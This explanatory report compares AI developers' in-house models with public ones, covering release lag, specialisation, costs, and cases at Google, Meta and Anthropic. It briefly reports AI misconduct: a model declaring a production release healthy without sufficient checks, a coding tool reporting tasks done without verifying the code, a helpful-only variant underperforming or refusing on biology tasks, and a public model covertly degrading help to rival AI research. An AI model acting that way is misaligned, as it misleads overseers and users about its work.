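# AI developers' in-house models and how they differ from public ones

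## What in-house models are and how they can differ from public ones

Companies that develop large AI models also use them to write software and run experiments, and some of the models they use are unavailable to anyone outside the company. An in-house model is a model, or a version of one, that only the developer's own staff and systems can use. A public model is one that outsiders can use through a product such as a chatbot, through a paid interface for programmers, or by downloading its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds.

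Much of the literature starts from the definition of internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The report defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". The system includes the model's weights and the prompts and databases around the model, which also affect what it can do. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a tool is in development while engineers are still building it and is deployed once it does useful work inside the company.

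*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does what it calls privileged tasks inside a developer, even if customers can use the model too. These tasks include AI R&D (the research and engineering that produce new AI models), generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure. The paper reserves the term "unreleased models" for those used only inside the developer. Its definition is better for assessing the risk of sabotage or error, because a public model with permission to change training code poses much the same hazards as a secret one. Apollo's definition, which covers only models used exclusively inside the developer, is the right one for comparing what staff have with what the public has.

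### From training to release

Developers first pretrain a large language model by training it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of material. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was announced by the American developer Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, lists public internet pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models among the pretraining material. After pretraining alone, a model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

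Post-training makes a pretrained model more useful. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a narrower set of data, such as several thousand well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. For a programming task, the grader can simply be a set of tests that the code passes or fails. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, says that improvements in AI increasingly come from this stage, where developers refine models for specific tasks. It is also the stage at which a company could most easily tailor a model to its own work.

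During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Each is a working model, so staff can use one before the final version is ready. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, and a growing number of staff used them, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. Before opening an early version of Mythos Preview to internal use on February 24, 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. It had not done this before, but it was worried that the model could damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. The system card came out 42 days later, on April 7. By then Anthropic had decided to give the model only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity, with no general release.

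So staff can use a model before the company has finished testing it or started selling it, unlike the order people expect with other products. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that testing before public release can't address misuse inside the company if internal use has already begun. Outside testers may also work with a different version from the one released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company gives them different iterations, some with and some without the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

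The developer settles a public model's filters, usage rules and price at release. An in-house version can branch off before then, from the raw pretrained model or any snapshot. It can also branch off afterwards, if the company fine-tunes the finished public model again or distils it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

### Five kinds of difference

Two versions of a model can be compared using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. A capability profile is how well a model does on each of many kinds of task, rather than one overall score. Profiles are uneven. According to heise online, general-purpose models that cope with complex problems can still fail at counting objects. Two models with the same average score may be good at quite different things.

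The simplest difference is that developers have models in-house before the public does. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. In August 2025 the company also had a model with gold-medal performance at the leading mathematics olympiad and was months away from releasing it, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased systems. Before Anthropic released its latest models in November 2026, its engineers used them for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Early access does not necessarily give staff a better model, because a snapshot from the middle of post-training is less finished than the model customers eventually get.

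In-house models can also differ from public ones because they are trained on private data. AI Frontiers gives the example of "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data for its own engineers. Fine-tuning on a company's code can build its conventions, internal libraries and function names into the weights, so that the model writes code in the house style without first looking everything up. Kwon and Casper argue that companies can do this continuously, since no outside customer depends on the in-house version staying the same.

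Two copies of the same weights can also perform very differently because of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and instructions. On their own, the weights turn text into more text. The harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and stores notes between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is one such harness. Customers connect it to their own private code and infrastructure, but only Anthropic can connect it to Anthropic's.

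Stix and colleagues sort the permissions that a developer might give an in-house system into reading (the codebase, the training data), writing (new code, new datasets) and executing (launching a training run, pushing code into use). In April 2025 they acknowledged that no public evidence showed which of these permissions any developer had granted. A little evidence has since appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which lists shortcomings that Anthropic observed in its own use of Mythos 5. In one case, the model reported a production release as healthy without sufficient checks, so it clearly had some access to live systems.

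In-house models can also have fewer usage restrictions. Developers commonly keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the public version's safeguards, for research and for testing dangerous capabilities. Even this version does not always comply fully. Anthropic saw the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5 consider refusing, or underperform, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

Restrictions outside the weights can also make two versions of a model perform differently. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 with identical weights. Mythos 5 is not strictly an in-house model, since vetted partners can use it, but Fable 5 is the public version. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate programs that detect requests on certain subjects. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well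 as Mythos 5 on most work, but only about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity.

One of those classifiers covers AI R&D, specifically building pretraining pipelines and distributed training infrastructure, and designing AI chips. Anthropic says it added the classifier because help with this work could speed up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. That reason does not obviously apply to Anthropic's own researchers.

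The last difference is computing power per task. A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 2% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a test suite can recognise a correct solution. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 98% for two hundred attempts. At Fable 5.2's public price of $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), the output for a 50,000-token attempt costs $2, and for two hundred attempts it costs $400. Few customers would spend that on one bug, but a developer with its own data centres might routinely do so for important research. The example overstates the benefit, because real attempts tend to fail in the same ways and many research questions have no test suite. Still, Charnock and colleagues think the effect matters enough that developers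 should disclose what share of their internal computing goes to in-house models.

### Release lag and specialisation

Pistillo observes that a developer's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. People often confuse these two kinds of gap between in-house and public models.

Release lag is the time between staff getting a model and the public getting the same model, so it ends at release. Specialisation is the further training or equipping of a model for one organisation's own tasks, code and tools. It has no set end date, because the company may never offer the result to anyone. Even if an outsider got the specialised model, much of its advantage might disappear outside the company's own systems. Of the five differences, earlier access is release lag, while private data and a custom harness are the usual means of specialisation. Looser restrictions and bigger computing budgets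 fit neither category neatly, because they can come with any in-house model and can continue after its release.

General-purpose models can also stay unreleased. Anthropic withheld one, Mythos Preview, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Its release lag is undefined because the public never got that model. But 105 days after Anthropic's staff started using it, the public got Fable 5, whose underlying model was more capable overall, though its cybersecurity abilities were mostly blocked. For most kinds of work, the effect was close to that of an ordinary release delay.

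Two hypothetical models show how different the gaps can look from outside. A company finishes pretraining a model, and on March 1 its staff start using a snapshot. Post-training continues, and on May 1 the company releases the finished version as Alder. Meanwhile, a small team creates a second model, Birch, by fine-tuning the March snapshot on the company's code, reviewers' comments and records of failed experiments. The team connects Birch to the training cluster and retrains it every week, and the company never releases it.

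During March and April, an outsider learns about Alder only if the company announces it or somebody leaks information. From May 1, anyone can pay for access, run benchmarks and compare Alder with its rivals, and the system card may give the date on which staff use began. If it doesn't, the model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest material in its training data, can still limit how long the release lag could have been. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.1 and released the model on September 1. The finished version cannot have existed before June, so its release lag was at most about three months. An outsider still cannot determine what Alder was like in March, because tests of the May version do not show how good the early snapshot was, which restrictions it lacked, or how much computing power staff gave it.

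Kwon and Casper list ways the public learns about a released system, including user reports, researchers' analysis, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, all of which require outside access. Nobody outside the company has access to Birch, so they know only what the company discloses or an employee lets slip. Even a small disclosure would help. If the company revealed that Birch was a fine-tuned relative of Alder, outsiders could infer something about its safety training, as Charnock and colleagues point out, although Birch branched off before Alder's post-training was complete.

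Birch's benchmark scores would help less, because it might do no better than Alder on a public programming benchmark, or even a little worse, and still fix faults in the company's training code in half the time. Any description of Birch would also go out of date quickly, since one written in March would miss three months of weekly retraining by June. An outsider who concluded from Alder's release lag that the company's staff were two months ahead of the public would be right about Alder but would have learned nothing about Birch.

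## Why a developer would tune models for its own work, and why it might not

A model like Birch, the hypothetical staff-only model that its developer retrains every week, takes money and computing power that the company could use for a model it can sell. Whether it is worth building depends on how much staff time the tuning saves, how long the advantage lasts, and whether the same training would have improved the public model. The published arguments are mostly theoretical. Many of them are about whether to release the best general model at all, and a good reason to keep a model in-house is not necessarily a reason to specialise it.

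### From scarce researchers to faster research

One reason to specialise is the cost of labour. Stix and colleagues call AI researchers the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, and they imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Much smaller gains could still be worth paying for. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One interviewee, who used to work at a leading developer, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries.

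A developer's own code, the history of every change to it, and reviewers' comments are also training data that its rivals cannot get. Private code is valuable enough that buyers have probably acquired defunct startups just to get it, according to Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026). A large AI developer already owns a great deal of such code, which records the kind of work the company wants a model to do.

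Private code is useful for training partly because a computer can turn it into practice tasks and grade the answers. Kourabi and Patel explain the method using SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks. Each task starts from a past code change that came with a description of the problem and tests. A program restores the code from before the change and runs the tests, at least one of which must fail. It then applies the human programmer's change and runs the tests again. The failing tests must now pass, and no other test may break. In training, the model gets the description and the old code, and earns a reward if its own change passes the tests.

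Most past changes fail these checks. SWE-rebench yielded 21,336 tasks from 450,000 changes (just under 5%). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model. At that rate, a company would need about 520,000 past changes to produce as many tasks from its own code. It could use fewer if it also had a model plant bugs in working code and kept the ones that broke a test. Kourabi and Patel think the leading developers probably combine the two methods.

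Tests can show whether code works, but not whether an experiment was worth running. Fifteen of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Tuning a model on a company's own work should therefore help its engineers more than it helps the people who decide what to study.

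The last step in the argument is that faster research improves every later model. An AI developer that saves its researchers' time may get a better model, which saves more time in the next round, whereas a law firm that saves its lawyers' time gets the benefit only once. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment because a company's choices about its in-house systems affect which products exist later, and when.

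This compounding depends on researchers' time being the main limit on research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments, not short of researchers. A researcher who codes an experiment in half the time still has to wait for the chips to run it.

### A scenario in which the best model stays in-house

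*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to a fictional company called OpenBrain, which concentrates on models that can speed up AI research because it wants to outpace its American and Chinese rivals. In late 2025 it finishes Agent-1, which is good at many things but best at helping with AI research. *AI 2027* gives three reasons for this: OpenBrain has prioritised those skills, its own codebases are relevant and high-quality training data, and code is easy to check automatically. OpenBrain also trains the model to use Slack, a workplace messaging program, so that it fits into the company's routines.

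In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-1 has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, so a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by *m* and doesn't affect the growth in computing power, overall progress speeds up by a factor of about (*m* + 1)/2, which is 1.25 for Agent-1.

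A good part of Inference Magazine's objection holds even in a scenario known for its very rapid progress. In that scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, in March 2027, but its algorithmic progress is still only four times as fast as it would be without AI. The rest of the research process cannot keep up with that much coding, and extra coding labour brings diminishing returns.

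OpenBrain specialises Agent-1 in AI research but still sells it once competitors have matched its previous public model. It keeps Agent-2 in-house from January 2027, mainly because of the dangers it cites, its wish to concentrate on its own research, and its lead over rivals. Further post-training is also still improving Agent-2 so much that there is little reason to turn it into a product yet. In July, as rivals approach the level OpenBrain had reached in January, it releases Agent-3-mini, which is cheaper and weaker than Agent-3.

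*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story, and its authors call much of it guesswork. By July 2025 they had pushed back their median date for a superhuman coder by a year and a half. The story can't show that real companies behave like OpenBrain, but release dates can be used to test its claim that a leader holds back its best model until rivals catch up.

### Competition and the model access gap

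Stix and colleagues give two reasons why competition might lead companies to limit outside access to their models. Both rest on their expectation that AI will become a "winner takes all" market, in which the first company to build AI that matches people at most tasks gains a lead that others cannot overcome. They cite a leaked memo in which Google's cofounder Sergey Brin wrote of a "final race" as a sign that companies already think this way. In such a market, they argue, a company that sells its best model helps its competitors catch up. It may also earn little from selling access compared with what it could gain by using the model itself.

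In *Quick takes*, Whitfill suggests that if OpenAI released a future GPT-8, a rival could catch up by using it to develop its own GPT-9, without having paid for the research behind the earlier models. Whitfill asks whether OpenAI could prevent this by legal or technical means. One reply predicts that companies will keep their best models for themselves and sell much weaker general models, strong but narrow ones, or products made with AI. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* adds that an advantage is worth less in total once several firms share it, so a model may earn more for its developer if nobody else can use it.

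Many researchers find this plausible. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 12 people cited preserving a competitive advantage as a reason to keep research-capable models in-house, 10 cited limited computing power, and 6 cited security. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep such models in-house and a fifth expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a broader prediction that also includes models reserved for governments. These opinions come from a small, self-selected group, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

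Stix and colleagues expect a company far ahead of its rivals to withhold its model, because they think the model's greatest value lies in research. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, which is mainly concerned with what the company can sell, argues that such a company should sell its model at a high markup, and that several companies that are roughly level should compete on products. It finds keeping the best model to build products that rivals can't match attractive only for a company with a narrow lead, which it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have. It concedes that withholding the model would probably destroy the income from paid API access, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has disavowed the idea.

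Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, looks at the consequences for outside safety researchers and auditors. The post calls the difference between their access and that of a developer's employees a "model access gap". It lists five possible causes, starting with the one Nardo expects to matter most:

1. The developer never releases its best model, or gives it only to selected partners such as the military.
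2. The developer releases the model months after its staff start using it.
3. The public version has safeguards that do not restrict staff.
4. The model costs too much, or the developer limits how much outsiders can use it.
5. Outsiders cannot fine-tune the model or otherwise adapt it to their own tasks.

Nardo thinks it more likely than not that AI systems better than any human researcher will stay out of general use until their developers have achieved superintelligence. Nardo also explains why a constant delay could matter more over time. In the forecast the post uses, the newest model in June 2028 makes software research 2.8 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it twice as fast, so a three-month delay would put outsiders behind by a factor of 1.4. By May 2029 the speedups are 1,700 and 84, and the same delay would put outsiders behind by a factor of about 20. Nardo expects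 these numbers to overstate the gap, because most outsiders do work that benefits less from AI than software research does.

Nardo is less worried about safeguards, because developers could verify users' identities and lift restrictions for trusted ones. Several commenters disagreed, and one said that Claude Fable 5 had blocked research involving pretraining even on toy models. Nardo expects philanthropists to cover much of the cost of access.

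Fine-tuning comes last on Nardo's list because Nardo expects skills learned from in-house tasks to carry over to outsiders' work, so an outsider who had the in-house model would gain little by tuning it further. If a company tunes Birch for its own work and sells only Alder, outsiders also miss the benefit of the tuning, but the cause is non-release, which is first on the list. The low rank of fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that specialisation has little effect.

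### When would a separate model pay for itself?

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer's engineers and researchers each cost it $1 million a year, including overheads. They already use the best general model, with good tools and full access to the company's code. Tuning a version of that model on the code would save them another 5% of their time, worth $50,000 per person per year.

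The tuned version costs $30 million a year. Of this, $14 million pays for the computing to retune it seven times as new general models appear, $10 million pays for a team of ten, and $6 million pays for testing, security and monitoring. The project breaks even when

staff × saving × yearly cost per person = yearly cost of the tuned version.

With a 5% saving, a company needs 600 staff to break even. A company with 2,000 would save $100 million, or $70 million after the $30 million cost, and would break even with a saving of just 1.5%.

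| Time saved beyond the general model | Staff needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 |
| 2% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 600 |
| 10% | 300 |

Less favourable assumptions raise the number of staff needed to break even. Suppose a new general model arrives every 51 days and the company needs 21 days to tune it, during which staff use the untuned version. They have the tuned version for only 30 days in every 51, and the company needs 1,020 staff to break even. If half the time they save is also spent waiting for experiments, it needs 2,040.

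Computing might also be worth far more than its price. If $1 of computing does replace $10 of researchers' salaries, using $14 million of it for tuning means giving up $140 million of research. The yearly cost rises to $156 million, and the company needs 3,120 staff even without the other two adjustments. Field and colleagues' interviewees gave scarce computing as a reason to keep models in-house, but it is also a reason not to use computing to tune a specialised model.

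On the other hand, measuring the benefits by salaries may understate them. If tuning makes each of three yearly releases one day earlier, and each day is worth $20 million in extra sales, the company gains $60 million a year. That is enough to cover the cost of tuning twice, regardless of staff size.

The 5% saving is the most important estimate, and it is easy to get wrong. It must be the saving compared with using a general model in an equally good harness. If a company compared its tuned model with working without AI, or with a public chatbot that could not see its code, it would credit the tuning with benefits that came from the general model or the tools.

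### Reasons to build one model for everyone

Developers have a strong financial reason to release models quickly. Dean W. Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was criticising government limits on who could use new models, but a company that voluntarily holds a model back loses the same sales. Ten of Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned financial pressure to release. One, a startup founder, said the leading developers need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to show investors growing revenue.

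Developers may also be able to earn more outside AI research than within it. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes this argument for the economy as a whole. According to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, one of its reasons is that R&D has historically contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. This figure does not determine what is most profitable for an individual AI company, but it suggests that the market for ordinary work is very large. A researcher at a leading developer told Field and colleagues that these companies know far more about AI than about any other field, and so have much to gain by selling to people who know those other fields.

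This is a good argument against withholding a general model but a much weaker one against specialising a model, because a company can sell Alder on schedule and still tune Birch for its staff.

A more direct objection to Birch is that it could soon be out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average since late 2025, compared with every 120 days in the period before. It also found that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the paper's benchmarks in 4.8 months. If another company can close that gap in under five months, a developer's next general model might overtake its own tuned version even sooner.

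However, those benchmarks do not test whether a model knows one company's code. A new general model would not know that code unless its developer had trained it on it. Benchmark scores are an imperfect guide even to ordinary work. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work after Kimi K3 scored higher on their benchmarks.

The company could also reuse practice tasks made from its own code to train each new version of Birch. Kourabi and Patel report that developers do this with simulated websites, which they buy once and reuse for later models. The company would still have to pay for the computing and testing each time.

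Separate versions also need separate upkeep. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, so the company cannot assume that Alder's safety tests apply to Birch. Stix and colleagues note that developers may discover through staff use what their systems can do and where they fail. If staff use Birch instead of Alder, the company learns less about its product.

Perhaps the best reason to build only one model is that coding skill may carry over from the company's own code to other software. Kourabi and Patel describe OpenAI pooling data from its separate training programmes and feeding it back into an intermediate stage of training, which improves its models in all areas. If practice on the company's code teaches a model to debug software in general, the company can include those tasks in Alder's training, which will benefit both staff and customers.

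This works less well for knowledge that is useful only inside the company or that the company wants to keep secret. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a developer would be reluctant to train a public model on its unpublished research. Competitors can also train their own models to imitate a public model's answers. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees gave this risk as a reason for companies to sell only smaller, distilled models. The company could therefore teach general programming skill to the public model and keep details of its internal libraries and failed experiments for a staff-only version. Or it could avoid a second model by putting those details in files that the harness supplies when a task needs them.

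### What each side predicts

If specialisation is worthwhile, developers will probably keep using staff-only versions after the general model goes on sale, and tune new ones when its successor arrives. Those versions should do clearly better than the general model on the company's own tasks, even if the two score about the same on public benchmarks, and they should help more with engineering than with choosing experiments. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that, as the most talented staff move to work on abilities that speed up research, public models will perform well below their potential on unrelated tasks for a year or two.

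If one general model is enough for a developer's own work, staff and customers should be using the same weights soon after training ends. Any tuned versions should disappear when the next general model comes out, and coding improvements that staff notice should soon reach customers. Staff might still get more done than customers, but only because of their tools, data access and computing budgets.

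If the argument from competition is right, release lags will get longer and more public models will be distilled from larger ones the public never sees. A comment in *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* adds that if in-house progress accelerates while releases stay evenly spaced, the public will see bigger and bigger jumps.

Evidence that staff had a better model two months before customers did would be consistent with any of these views. To find out whether tuning itself helps, a developer would have to compare the tuned model with its newest general model on its own tasks, using the same harness and amount of computing.

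## Reports of models built for staff or not released

News reports about in-house models rarely compare them with public ones. Journalists usually work from leaked documents and conversations with unnamed employees. From these they can learn that a model exists, what the company built it for and sometimes when staff got it, but seldom how well it works. The best-documented reports of specialised in-house models are about Google.

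### Google's models for its own engineers

In February 2024 Google had a language model called Goose that only its employees could use. *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'* (Langley, 2024) described it from internal documents that Business Insider had reviewed. According to the documents, Goose was a "descendant of Gemini", Google's main family of models, and Google had trained it on "25 years of engineering expertise". It could answer questions about Google's technologies, write code for the company's internal systems, and edit existing code when an engineer described a change in ordinary language.

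Goose could take in about 28,000 tokens at a time, or fewer than 3,000 lines of code at roughly ten tokens per line. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of lines. An engineer could show Goose only a small part of Google's code in any one request, which was a good reason to train it on the rest. Private training data is one of the five kinds of difference between in-house and public models.

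Langley could not establish whether Goose was fully working, and Google did not respond to a request for comment. The quoted passages describe what Google wanted Goose to do and include no test results. They also do not define "engineering expertise", which could mean code alone or code plus design documents, reviews and bug reports.

Two years later, Google was relying more heavily on models trained on its own code, according to an April 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site. The Decoder summarises the report in *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. The report also described a new team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The team was working to improve Gemini at long programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch, because Google's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better.

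The Information's sources were unnamed people inside Google. McNamee, in *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, notes that three of them identified the engineer Sebastian Borgeaud as the team's leader, but doesn't say how many made the claim about models trained on Google's code. That claim is more believable because a different news outlet, using different evidence, reported on Goose. Google's own paper on its GfG model, which includes measurements, is even better evidence.

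All the summaries agree that Google can't release these models, so the gap between them and public models has no planned end. The summaries give different reasons. The Decoder attributes this to how different Google's code looks from the public code that developers normally use to train coding models. heise online's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* attributes it to the trade secrets in the models. The reason matters for judging what the public is missing, because a model trained on unusual code might be of little use outside Google, while one containing trade secrets might be very useful to a competitor, which gives Google a strong reason to withhold it.

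The summaries also repeat a claim that these models can help Google build better public ones. The Decoder lists this separately from faster internal development, but does not explain how it would work. Google might reuse the training methods and practice tasks that worked best on its own code, or have the in-house model write or grade training examples for the public model. Either way, the public model would eventually gain some of the in-house model's skill, but not its knowledge of Google's systems. If the in-house model only helps engineers finish the next Gemini sooner, customers get a better product but none of the specialised training.

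The Information also obtained a memo from Google cofounder Sergey Brin, who was directly involved with the DeepMind team. Brin wrote that Google must "turn our models into primary developers" of code, and he required every engineer working on Gemini to use in-house agents for complex, multi-step tasks. He told employees that better coding was a step towards AI that could improve itself. Google also tracked and ranked each team's use of Jetski, its internal coding tool.

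The memo is good evidence of what Google's leaders wanted, and it fits the argument that companies specialise models to speed up their own research. It does not show whether the models were good. Heavy use is a common kind of evidence for a tool's quality, but the orders and rankings make it less reliable here, because engineers may use a tool heavily when their managers are tracking its use.

Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that Google was releasing its smaller Flash models quickly but had not sped up its flagship line. An outsider could not tell from this whether Google was keeping a strong flagship model for its staff or hadn't finished one.

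### Meta's recordings of its staff

Meta collected training data from its own employees for its Model Capability Initiative. The initiative's stated purpose was to improve products for the public, so it does not seem to be another case of specialisation.

In April 2026, after seeing a memo to staff, Reuters revealed Meta's programme to record employees' computer use for AI training. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes software on US employees' work computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots, within a list of work apps and websites. Meta's models had trouble with basic operations such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesperson told Fortune that Meta was building agents to help people with everyday computer tasks, so its models needed examples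 of how people do them.

Employees objected almost immediately. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* drew on interviews with staff and screenshots of internal discussions, in which employees asked how Meta would avoid recording their health and financial information. The software could record employees in Gmail, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested not checking personal email at work. He also told employees they could not opt out on a company laptop. Meta excluded its European employees because of privacy and labour laws there.

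By early June more than 1,500 workers had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or apply for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). On June 22 Meta stopped the recording altogether. Documents reviewed by Reuters had shown that anyone at the company could read sensitive employee data, reportedly including private conversations, performance data and transcriptions (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

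Meta had not restarted the programme by mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). The company described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

Meta had private recordings of its staff using software, but nobody has shown that it trained an in-house model on them. Dropdown menus work much the same way at other companies, so a model that learned to use them from Meta's staff could be just as helpful to an accountant elsewhere. If Meta trained a public agent on the recordings, they would create no lasting gap between the models available to staff and to customers.

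The one hint of an internal purpose is a memo, quoted by Platformer, in which Bosworth described a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. An agent for Meta's own offices could benefit from recordings of how staff use internal tools. But the memo describes an aim, and Meta collected the data for only about two months.

### Staff settings in Claude Code

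A company can also give its staff a better version of a tool while everyone uses the same model. Evidence for this comes from the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had apparently uploaded all of the code to a site for sharing software, instead of only the finished version that computers run. *Inside Claude Code*, an account of the leak, counts more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error.

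*The Claude Code Leak*, a pseudonymous blog post by oldeucryptoboi, reports that those files included a setting that identified Anthropic's employees. According to the post, the setting gave employees the same model with better software around it. One difference was how the tool checked its work. The public version reported a task as done once it had written the code, whether or not the code worked.

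If the post is right, this is an unusually clear example of a difference in harness, because the weights were the same. However, the post is a much weaker source than the reports of the leak itself. Anthropic confirmed that the code was genuine, but the blogger may have misinterpreted it.

Even if this interpretation is correct, the purpose of the setting is uncertain. Software companies often try out new features on their own staff before releasing them, so the setting may have marked features that were due for release, which would make it a case of release lag in the harness. If Anthropic meant to keep the features for its staff, the setting was closer to specialisation. It is also unclear from the source code how much the extra checking helped. Customers could get some of the same benefit by telling the public version to run tests before it finished.

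### Mythos Preview and Carbon

The dates are much clearer for general models that staff got first. Anthropic published the date staff got Claude Mythos Preview. A leak gives the latest date by which Google staff must have had Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model (all dates in 2026) | Staff | Selected outside partners | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7 | Never; Fable 5 followed on June 9 |
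| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | September 30 | October 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By October 10 | October 28 | November 10 |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, which matches Anthropic's dates. Outsiders learned about the model by accident shortly before the announcement, when Fortune obtained a draft Anthropic blog post in late March. The draft described a new tier of model, then called Capybara, that was larger and more capable than Anthropic's existing best. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for about a month by then.

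The February date comes from Anthropic, so there is little reason to doubt it. It is less certain what staff had on that date, because Anthropic called it the "first early version" and most of the test results it published in April came from the final snapshot.

There is also no sign that Anthropic had specialised Mythos Preview for its own work. It reported strong general abilities and a leap in cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the model's unusually large gains were not caused by AI speeding up its research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. If that judgement is right, Mythos Preview is not an example of the compounding that would make in-house models valuable to their developers.

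Anthropic chose to withhold the model, though its safety policy did not require it to. The company later split its models into Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June. That split has continued with newer models. Only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use the current Mythos model, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

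At launch, one of Fable 5's restrictions on AI research was hidden. According to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*, when Anthropic's software detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI model, it made Fable 5 less useful without telling the user. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on AI research that month could have mistaken a low score caused by this restriction for a lack of ability.

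The public learned of Carbon while Google was still testing it. On October 10, Chinese news outlets summarised a Business Insider report that Google's staff were using Carbon, a new version of Gemini 4, in Jetski. 杨 (2026) writes in *编程体验接近Opus 5.5？* that Business Insider had spoken to employees and seen internal documents and messages. One employee thought coding with Carbon felt like using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but added that it needed more testing. Google declined to comment.

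Google announced Carbon on October 28 for selected cybersecurity defenders only. It said it wanted to gather feedback and improve the safeguards before a wider release. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that release on November 10. The release lag was at least 31 days, and probably somewhat longer, because staff must have had the model before a journalist heard about it.

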